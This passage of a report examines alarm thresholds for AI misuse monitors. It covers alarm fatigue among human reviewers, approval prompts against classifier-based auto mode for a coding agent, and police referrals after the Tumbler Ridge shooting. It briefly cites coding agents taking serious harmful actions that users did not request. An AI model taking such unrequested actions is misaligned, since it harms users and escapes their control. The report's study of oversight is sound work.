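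This result assumes that extra false alarms make people worse at handling alarms they would otherwise have handled well, a decline called alarm fatigue. B is the same monitor as A with a lower threshold, so it raises an alarm on every harmful conversation that A detects, plus others. If reviewers at B still acted on 90% of the alarms that A would also have raised, B would stop at least as much harm as A. Researchers have studied alarm fatigue much more in hospitals, network security and air traffic control than among people who review the alarms of AI monitors.

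### Alarms in intensive care

In 2010, the press reported that a patient had died at a prestigious American hospital. The patient's monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Drew, Harris and colleagues counted every monitor alarm over 31 days in five intensive care units with 77 beds in total (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

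Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm problems and found that 88.8% were false. The false share ranged from about a third for ventricular fibrillation, which is lethal without treatment, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the recordings, set off 45% of the alarms they checked, so the overall figure might be quite different in another month.

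Some of the excess came from thresholds that nobody had adjusted. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat with a rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's default threshold for a high heart rate was 130. The monitor raised 15,433 alarms about the rate and 15,296 about the irregular rhythm, which the staff already knew about. Drew and colleagues note that the nurse could have raised the threshold to 150 for this patient.

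Even a true alarm may not call for action. The nurse scientists confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, not counting those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the confirmed episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Precision therefore overstated how useful the alarms were.

The study shows how many alarms nurses face, but it did not record how they responded. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, people generally accept that more alarms mean more fatigue, but there is little evidence on how strong the link is and no agreed way to measure fatigue. False alarms can also do harm when nurses answer all of them. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working hours reacting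 to alarms.

### A sepsis model at hundreds of hospitals

Software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is closer to an AI monitor because it gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, supplies such a model to hundreds of American hospitals. When researchers tested the first version in 2021, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports these figures and also that Epic disputed the study.

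About 60% of the patients whom the model missed still received antibiotics in time, because doctors and nurses watch their patients whether or not an alert goes off. The formula above counts only harm that people prevent because of an alarm, so it understates protection wherever staff can notice danger without one.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the threshold in each system to detect 60% of sepsis cases. Precision was 13% to 26%, up from 7% to 14% for the first version. The score needed to reach 60% detection was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another system's threshold could get a very different detection rate.

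The model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes and can raise repeated alerts about the same patient. Staff who checked every alert would have to go through 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. As in the intensive care study, this figure measures the burden on staff, and the researchers did not test whether that burden led staff to ignore real cases.

### Security analysts and "benign triggers"

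In 2013, attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target and installed software to steal customers' card details. Target had recently bought a $1.6 million detection system, which raised an alarm about the software. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The system could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off.

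Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) describe this case in *99% False Positives*. They explain that turning off automatic responses is common because security teams don't trust tools that raise so many false alarms and fear that an automatic action will disrupt the business. False alarms can therefore weaken protection both by making companies rely on people instead of automatic blocks and by making those people less likely to act.

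"99% False Positives" reports a survey of 20 security practitioners and interviews with 21 from seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, not a measurement. In earlier interviews by other researchers, analysts did not consider false alarms a major problem.

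Part of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as a false alarm. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that many of their alarms were "benign triggers", in which the tool detects what it was built to detect but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold drop tables, a type of folding table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database. The virologist in the earlier discussion of Anthropic's policy is a similar case, because the virologist's question is legitimate but falls within the classifier's rules.

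Raising the threshold is a poor way to deal with benign triggers, because an order for a table can score as high as a real attack. A threshold high enough to ignore the order would also miss the attack. The analysts instead relied on their knowledge of the customer's network and business. A reviewer of AI conversations often has only the conversation and some account data, and would find it harder to tell a penetration tester from a real attacker.

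Pressure can also make people respond too much. Some of the analysts, who worked for firms that monitor other companies' networks, described colleagues who escalated almost anything suspicious for fear of missing something and looking incompetent. If reviewers escalate every alarm, their response rate is perfect, but they don't filter out any false alarms.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly decided whether an alarm was real 83% of the time, but they could seldom justify the decision correctly. The 83% is a rough figure because there were only 12 participants.

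If reviewers at A judged 83% of both real and false alarms correctly, they would confirm 58 of the 70 real ones each day, but also about 850 of the 5,000 false ones. Only about 6% of the confirmed cases would be harmful. A company that acts on confirmed cases, for example by closing accounts, would mostly punish innocent people, so serious measures need further checks.

### Why people miss rare things

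People also overlook rare things when no alarm is involved. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and later experiments have found it in trained radiologists and airport security screeners.

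A reviewer working through a monitor's alarms also rarely sees a real case. About 1.4% of the alarms at A are real, which is close to the rarest condition in Wolfe's experiment, and at B the share is below 0.1%. Better precision therefore saves reviewers' time and may also make them more likely to recognise a harmful case when they see one. The 30% figure can't be applied directly to these reviewers, though, because reading a conversation is very different from glancing at an image.

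Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of the resulting misses are easy to prevent. A button that lets reviewers reopen a case they have just dismissed might help if hasty responses are the main problem. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. That button would do little for someone who never noticed the target, but shorter shifts or more varied work might help.

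### Air traffic controllers who did not tune out

The best evidence against alarm fatigue comes from air traffic control, where software warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to get too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined flight tracks around 495 of these alerts to see whether each alert was true and what the controller did. They looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard many false alerts ignore true ones or respond late.

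A study of conflict alerts in air traffic control found that 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they left true alerts unanswered or responded more slowly. The companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), compared five centres and found no link between the share of false alerts and how often aircraft got too close.

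This study tested the assumption behind the comparison of A and B more directly than the hospital studies did, because it separated responses to true alerts from responses to false ones. Controllers seem to have been ignoring the false alerts, although a count of all unanswered alerts would have suggested a cry wolf effect.

Controllers may have coped so well for several reasons. They watch the aircraft themselves and often changed a plane's course before the alert went off. The alert was a backup that they could judge against what they already knew, and they relied on it more when a conflict was hard to visualise. More than half of the alerts were also true, so every alert was worth checking.

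People who review flagged conversations at an AI company have neither advantage, because they cannot follow 10 million conversations and learn of a case only when the monitor flags it. The finding is more relevant to a programmer who closely follows an agent's work and gets an occasional warning.

The study also did not test what happens when nearly all alerts are false; its highest false-alert rate was 58%. Much higher rates occur in aviation. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African airspace to be false. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en-route centres were nuisance alerts. They based this estimate partly on whether controllers responded,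 so it cannot be used to judge whether controllers were right to ignore the warnings.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

The closest thing to a direct study of people supervising an AI system concerns Claude Code. Under manual approval, the agent asks the user before running most commands. This is like a monitor with its threshold set to zero, so catching a dangerous command depends entirely on the user.

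Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and later reported 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped paying attention, because if 99% of the commands were safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, rather than because they think it is dangerous.

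In a controlled experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The classifier behind auto mode, which approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

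Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like alarm fatigue, although some of the decline may arise because people who approve prompts without reading them get through more prompts. Mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for the testers, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it wanted to make auto mode the default. But even if real users were three times as careful, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

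According to the published counts, the testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so blocking every command that either of them rejected would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Blocking only the commands that both rejected would have stopped 137, or 13%. A company that sends a monitor's alarms to inattentive people and acts only when they agree loses most of the monitor's benefit. People might pay more attention to a rare prompt marked as suspicious than to the fiftieth routine one, but the experiment did not test this.

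Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Also, if the safety systems flag attempts that auto mode has already blocked, those sessions would lower auto mode's percentage without showing that it prevents more harm than a careful user would.

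### What auto mode gives up

Auto mode's slower second check cuts false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises misses from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic therefore accepts letting through about ten more of every hundred dangerous actions.

The response rate helps explain this choice. Auto mode blocks actions without waiting for anyone, so the full system stops every dangerous action it detects, which is 83% of them. If Anthropic instead sent the first check's alarms to users, users would have to refuse 89% of the dangerous actions they saw to stop as many. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would stop about 13% of all dangerous actions.

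Anthropic could also let the first check block actions by itself, but it would then block one harmless action in twelve. Auto mode returns to manual approval after twenty blocks in a session. False alarms alone would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions on average, compared with about 5,000 when both checks are used. The more sensitive setting would therefore return long sessions to manual approval by users who, judging by the experiment, miss most dangerous commands.

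Users can also avoid the checks altogether, so an annoying monitor may protect only the people patient enough to leave it on. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who read every command, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

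In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier can only infer what the user agreed to, so asking the user in these cases would probably catch more dangerous actions than prompting them about every command, as long as the questions stayed rare enough for people to read them.

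### Keeping the response rate up

Ranking alarms is the simplest remedy. Reviewers who start with the highest scores see the most likely harms before they tire, and the alarms they don't reach are less likely to matter. Ranking by probability alone would put a near-certain case of spam above a possible bomb plot, so the order should also reflect how bad the harm would be. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 47% of analysts said they used an alert's severity rating to decide how to process it, and 58% used their knowledge of what was normal on the network.

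Grouping repeated alarms can greatly reduce their number. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silences further sepsis alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. Alerts fell substantially, but precision stayed low because the rule still allows a first alert about patients who should not have set one off. Silencing is also risky if the patient gets worse during those eight hours. A monitor that groups alarms by account could reduce this risk by raising a new alarm when the score jumps or a different kind of harm appears.

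A company can also plant known test cases among the real ones, as airports do. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener right afterwards that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

A company can measure the response rate with planted cases, but it can't learn the rate from real alarms unless someone checks them again. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study that added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. An AI company could test its reviewers the same way, although it would need a fair number of cases. If reviewers caught 90 of 100 planted harms, their true rate could easily be anywhere from 83% to 94%. These cases don't measure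 what the monitor misses, because the company inserts them after the monitor has done its work.

Planting test cases can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes on 250 screens, only 10% of which contained one. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers scattered 50 extra screens with a T among the others and pointed out the letter after each answer, and false alarms stayed rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback also helped but increased false alarms.

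In another of Becker's experiments, people looked for a T or an O, and how much the planted cases helped with each letter depended on how often it appeared among them. Eye tracking suggested that people had learned to look for the features of the planted targets rather than to search more thoroughly. Reviewers who practise on last year's attacks may therefore get better only at recognising attacks of that kind, so a company would have to keep adding new ones. Planting cases as densely as in the first experiment would also take up a sixth of the reviewers' workload.

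The last remedy is to limit how many alarms each person gets. Refineries and other industrial plants follow alarm management standards, such as ISA-18.2, that include targets for this. A target for plant operators would not suit people who read conversations, but a company could find its own by planting test cases on busy and quiet days and comparing how many its reviewers catch. This limit differs from the staffing limit discussed earlier because people may be able to open far more alarms in a day than they can judge properly.

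Suppose a reviewer's 50 highest-scoring alarms each day contain three real harms and the next 50 contain one. If the reviewer catches 90% of the harms when reading 50 alarms but only 60% when reading 100, they stop an average of 2.7 harms a day by reading 50 and 2.4 by reading all 100. In that case, the company should raise the threshold or hire a second reviewer for the other 50.

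## When an alarm should lead to a report to the police

Once a reviewer confirms that an alarm is real, the company has to decide how to respond. The most serious step is telling the police, since after that the company no longer controls what happens to the user. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. OpenAI's monitor had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, and staff had read the conversations and closed the account without telling the police.

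### Several thresholds in a row

A case at OpenAI goes through at least three decisions before it reaches the police. Only the first uses a score threshold. In the other two, people apply a written standard. Like a threshold, a standard can be too strict and miss real threats, or too lax and cause false alarms.

| Decision | Who makes it | Cost of a false alarm | Result of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
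| Flag the conversation | Automated systems | A reviewer's time and some of the user's privacy | Nobody reads the conversation |
| Ban the account | Trained reviewers | The user loses the account, but can appeal | A dangerous user keeps access |
| Refer to the police | Investigators, with expert advice on difficult cases | Police investigate a harmless person | The police get no warning |

The same person could reasonably want a very low threshold for flagging a conversation for review and a much higher one for reporting it to the police. Suppose that missing a future attacker is a million times as bad as wasting ten minutes of a reviewer's time and a thousand times as bad as a needless police visit. By the cost formula, a reviewer should then read any conversation with at least a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack, but the company should call the police only if the chance is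 at least about one in a thousand.

Before OpenAI refers a case to the police, it investigates the case and rates the overall risk against structured criteria. It does this for only a small number of cases, so a reviewer who dismisses a case too early also prevents a referral.

### The account OpenAI closed in June 2025

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February 2026 that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then assessed it. By her account, the reviewers banned the user for breaking OpenAI's rules but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for telling the police.

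*Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations. Some of them wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who overruled the safety staff. The province bases this claim on what whistleblowers told the Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

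On 10 February 2026, the user shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police afterwards. Once her name became public, the company discovered that she had opened and used a second ChatGPT account after the ban, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*.

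Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. In a letter after the meeting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. Altman later apologised to the town, and Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him as "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

### What changed in the referral standard

The standard's main wording barely changed. Edelson quotes the earlier policy as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's April 2026 statement still requires an imminent and credible risk to others.

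OpenAI has changed the evidence it needs to meet its standard for reporting a user to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to treat the risk as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts also now help to assess difficult cases. OpenAI made both changes itself, after consulting experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. It has since promised to keep revising the criteria with the Canadian government, but no outside body has to approve them.

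OpenAI now seems to interpret "imminent" broadly. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so a standard that would have led to a report on this user in June 2025 must cover people who are not about to act. The other possibility is that the conversations contained signs of more immediate danger, which would make the original decision not to report harder to defend.

O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago" and described changes to the referral protocol over the same period, so OpenAI had apparently begun loosening its criteria before the shooting. The letter does not mention any review of accounts that the company had banned under the old criteria. A company that lowers its referral threshold can apply the new one to closed cases as well as new ones. If OpenAI had done this, it might have referred the June account to the police before the attack.

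### Which part of the system failed

The classifier raised an alarm on the first account months before the attack, and people read the conversations, so a more sensitive classifier would have made no difference at that point.

What happened with the second account is less clear. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it. Owen (2026) reports in *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* that court filings describe advice ChatGPT gave her on the day of the attack. By then the first account had been closed for months. OpenAI learned of the second only after her name became public, so either its monitor raised no alarm about the later conversations or nobody connected the alarm to the earlier ban. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the automated thresholds for violence.

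The husband of the murdered educational assistant has since alleged in an amended complaint that the shooter also repeatedly had ChatGPT write stories in which she committed gun violence, including a mass shooting in a mall. The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026) dates the stories to the months before the attack.

A monitor that flagged every request for a story about a shooting would mostly flag people who enjoy crime fiction, much as the security tools in the previous section raised alarms about folding tables. If the complaint is accurate, this user stood out because she repeatedly returned to the subject and cast herself as the killer. A monitor that checks one message at a time would miss that pattern, and even the whole history would not be enough to determine whether she intended to act.

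Whether the decision not to refer the account was a mistake depends on what the reviewers could have known in June 2025. OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account is weak evidence of a mistake, because the company made it after learning what the user had done, and anyone who reads the conversations with that knowledge will find warning signs.

The reports that some employees wanted to call the police at the time are better evidence, since those employees did not know the outcome. But the strength of this evidence depends on how often they recommended a referral. They had probably noticed something unusual if this was one of three cases in which they recommended it that year, but if it was one of 500, the leadership would not have learned much about this user from their advice.

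OpenAI could test for hindsight bias. It could mix the June 2025 conversations with those of other accounts it banned for violence, remove the names, and ask reviewers unfamiliar with the case which accounts they would refer to the police under each version of the standard. If they chose this account and only a few others, the old threshold was too high. If they could not tell it apart from hundreds of others, the case looks clear only because of what happened later.

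### How many accounts look the same

To judge the threshold, outsiders would need to know how many people OpenAI bans for similar conversations and how many of them later hurt anyone. The company's regular figures include neither number. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts reports of child exploitation and government requests for user data, including 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but not bans for violence.

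OpenAI announced that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier total for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

That total could produce very different results. Suppose that one in 100 of the people referred would otherwise have attacked someone, and that the police stop half of those attacks. Then 200 referrals a quarter prevent one attack, and 198 of the people referred would not have attacked anyone. If only one in 1,000 would have attacked, the same number of referrals each quarter prevents one attack every two and a half years, or one for about every 2,000 referrals.

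Even OpenAI may not know which is closer, because it cannot easily learn whether a banned user in another country later committed a crime. Outcomes are also hard to interpret after a referral. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one or there may never have been any danger. Users whom OpenAI banned but did not refer would give a cleaner estimate. Researchers with access to criminal records could follow a sample of them, but OpenAI would have to disclose the identities of people it had decided not to report.

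### What referring more people would cost

The cost formula seems to justify many more referrals. Suppose a mass shooting is as bad as 100,000 needless police visits, and a visit stops half of those who would otherwise carry one out. A referral is then worthwhile for anyone with more than about a one-in-50,000 chance of committing a mass shooting. Few people would call a risk that small "credible", let alone "imminent".

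Nobody can estimate such small probabilities from a conversation, though, and the police could not handle the number of reports. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. If one in 10,000 of 500 million users exceeded the threshold, the police would receive 50,000 names. They would probably give each one very little attention and stop far fewer than the half of attacks assumed above.

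A police visit can also do serious harm. Officers who have heard that someone is planning a shooting arrive expecting a gun, and a frightened or confused person may react badly. The police may search the person's home or question their employer. They may also have the wrong person, because someone other than the account's owner may have typed the messages.

OpenAI cited a case in Brazil as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots. It had passed information to the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI forwarded the information to Brazil's justice ministry. According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

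The referral may have saved a child's life, or the man may have lost nearly two months of freedom over things he never meant to do. The lawyer's complaint matters either way, because a violent sentence can mean something different when it answers a chatbot's question or continues a story the chatbot began. A company that refers a user should therefore send both sides of the exchange.

Many American schools pay for programs such as Gaggle, which scans what pupils write in their school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that officials in Lawrence, Kansas, had dismissed most of their Gaggle alerts as non-issues, including some about homework. A school can often resolve a false alarm by talking to a pupil the staff already know. An AI company has no such easy way to check, so if its alerts were no more precise than the ones in Lawrence, most of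 the people it reported to the police would be harmless.

Referrals could also discourage people from seeking help. Someone who has violent thoughts and does not want to act on them may tell a chatbot because telling a person feels too risky. If they expect OpenAI to call the police, they may say nothing, and the company loses its chance to direct them to a helpline or a doctor. People who do intend violence may move to a model that nobody monitors. A lower referral threshold could therefore reduce the number of dangerous conversations that reach the monitor. The cost formula does not include this effect because it is based on the assumption that people will keep writing the same things.

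A referral can also fail to prevent an attack. Particle News' *OpenAI declined to alert police after ChatGPT flagged suspect's violent plans* mentions earlier police welfare checks and a temporary seizure of weapons in the Tumbler Ridge case. If that is right, a report from OpenAI would have reached officers who already had reason to worry, and they might have acted sooner. But it would also mean that earlier police involvement had not prevented the attack.

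### Steps short of the police

A company has options between ignoring a doubtful case and calling the police. Responses that do less harm when the alarm is false justify lower thresholds, for the same reason that a fallback does.

OpenAI announced several measures in October 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their child's account over violence.

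Alerting a parent is less drastic than calling the police and may be more useful, since a parent can judge whether a remark was a joke and may know whether there is a gun in the house. But alerting a parent also requires a threshold. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. The test covered danger to the user, not to others, so it does not measure how well alerts about violence work.

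### What the law requires

Canada's government responded to the shooting by threatening to regulate chatbots, and in June 2026 it introduced Bill C-34. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) calls the bill's Digital Safety Act one of the first Canadian laws that would place safety duties directly on chatbot operators. Companies would have to act responsibly and have protocols for intervening in crises involving violence, suicide or self-harm, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). They would also have to be open about their thresholds for reporting a crisis, according to To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media*.

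The bill is not yet law. By August it had reached second reading in the House of Commons. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warned that the scope of the bill's duties was largely unknown because later regulations would define them. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but considered it weaker than the province had wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

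An opinion article in the Epoch Times argues that the bill's vague duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. This worry about excessive reporting is reasonable if a company can be fined for missing an attacker but not for a needless referral. The regulations could reduce the problem by also penalising careless referrals, or by protecting companies that follow an approved standard in good faith.

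A legal duty also raises constitutional questions that a company's voluntary policy may not. Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill, tabled in October, lists freedom of expression, liberty and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the proposed measures may affect (*Bill C-34*, 2026).

The courts may act before Parliament does. British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026, seeking damages and an order to change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Survivors and families have also sued, and 30 new plaintiffs raised the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history. In December a California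 judge ordered the conversations released, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

Existing duties to report are clearest where the material itself is illegal. US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. A reviewer who sees an illegal image doesn't have to predict what the user will do next. For threats to life, the federal Stored Communications Act allows the providers it covers to disclose messages in an emergency but does not oblige them to. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is less clear how far that duty extends to a private conversation with a chatbot.

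American law has faced a similar question about therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes that a patient seriously threatens someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The comparison favours the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs in one respect, because OpenAI's staff had read the conversations and some reportedly thought them dangerous enough to report to the police. But a therapist knows the patient, and in *Tarasoff* the patient had made clear whom he meant to kill. A court that applied the same duty to a chatbot company would have to decide how much a reviewer must know about a stranger before the duty applies, and whether it applies when the user has named no victim.

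## Checking the threshold on live traffic

After choosing a threshold, a company still has to check whether it works on real users. Harm is far rarer in live traffic than in most test sets. People seldom label conversations that raised no alarm, so the company regularly sees false alarms but almost never sees misses. Users may write in languages that the test set barely covered. An update to the classifier can shift every score, and an update to the AI model changes the answers that the monitor scores. Attackers also learn which wordings don't trigger the alarm and reuse them.

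### Thresholds that did not carry over

Dang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with monitors that reject images a classifier is likely to get wrong. They used 24 monitors and nine kinds of threat, including unfamiliar objects, blurred pictures and images altered to fool the classifier. The best thresholds came from tuning on ordinary images plus examples of the same threat the monitor would face in the test. The monitors did worse without those examples, which a monitor meant to catch unexpected threats will usually lack.

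Thresholds tuned with examples of the eight other threats did no better than thresholds tuned on ordinary images alone, and on some measures did worse. Adding examples of the right threat to those eight made no detectable difference either, because they were too small a share of the total. The researchers' explanation is that such varied threats spread the scores too widely for any cut-off to fit well. Monitors that read conversations may behave differently from these older image networks, but the result is a reason to tune a cyberattack threshold on cyberattacks rather than on a large collection of assorted misuse.

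Detectors of AI-written text have failed much more badly. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, trained such classifiers by two methods. The standard method pushes each score towards the correct label, and the other trains the classifier to score AI texts above human ones. The standard classifier was slightly better on student essays from the researchers' own dataset, so anyone who tested only on those would have chosen it. But on essays from elsewhere, its best false-alarm rate was 91.41%, with a detection rate of 85.72%, so it was more likely to flag a human-written essay than an AI-written one. The other classifier caught 84.16% of the AI essays with a false-alarm rate of 0.66%.

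Epic's sepsis model, which needed very different thresholds in different health systems, showed a milder form of the problem.

### Sampling on both sides of the threshold

Reviewers can estimate precision by labeling a random sample of alarms. To estimate the detection rate, they also have to label some conversations that raised no alarm, because the rate depends on how many harmful ones the monitor missed. A purely random sample of these conversations hardly helps. At operating point B in the earlier example, the monitor misses ten harmful conversations a day among the 9.9 million that raise no alarm, so a random sample of 10,000 would include one of them about once in a hundred tries.

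Missed harms are probably most common just below the threshold, so it makes sense to sample more heavily there and correct for it afterwards by weighting each harmful case found. The weight is the number of conversations in the case's score band divided by the number labelled in that band. Suppose the service runs at B for 30 days and reviewers label 10,000 conversations in each of three bands.

| Score band | Conversations | Harmful ones found | Weight | Estimated total |
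|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the threshold | 3,000,000 | 9 | 300 | 2,700 |
| The 100,000 just below it | 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Everything lower | 296,900,000 | 0 | 29,690 | 0 |

Without the weights, the monitor seems to have caught 9 harmful conversations out of 29, or 31%. With them, it caught about 2,700 out of 2,900, or 93%. The true rate at B is 90%, because another 100 missed harms are in the lowest band, where the sample contained none.

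The estimates also need confidence intervals. At 95% confidence, finding nine cases in the top band's sample is consistent with an average of 4 to 17, so the band could hold between 1,200 and 5,100 harmful conversations. The bottom band's estimate is much less certain. Finding no cases in 10,000 conversations is consistent with a rate as high as 0.03%, or about 89,000 missed harms across 296.9 million conversations, which would make the detection rate about 3%. Reducing the upper limit to 300 missed harms would take about three million labels with no harm among them.

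The estimated false-alarm rate, by contrast, stays very close to 1% whatever the lower bands contain.

Labelling mistakes also matter more in the lowest band. If a reviewer marks one harmless conversation in that band as harmful, the estimate rises by 29,690. A second person should therefore check every conversation labelled harmful in a band with a large weight.

Labeling a random sample of conversations can't establish the detection rate when harm is this rare, so a company needs other evidence. A more thorough model can check a far larger sample of the lowest band and pass anything suspicious to people, although it may miss the same kinds of harm as the monitor. Reports from victims, police and outside researchers are more independent. If such reports identified 40 harmful conversations and the monitor had flagged 30 of them, the detection rate for that kind of case would be 75%, with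 an interval from about 59% to 87%. These reports include only harms that somebody noticed and traced to the service, so the cases aren't a random sample.

### How many cases a test needs

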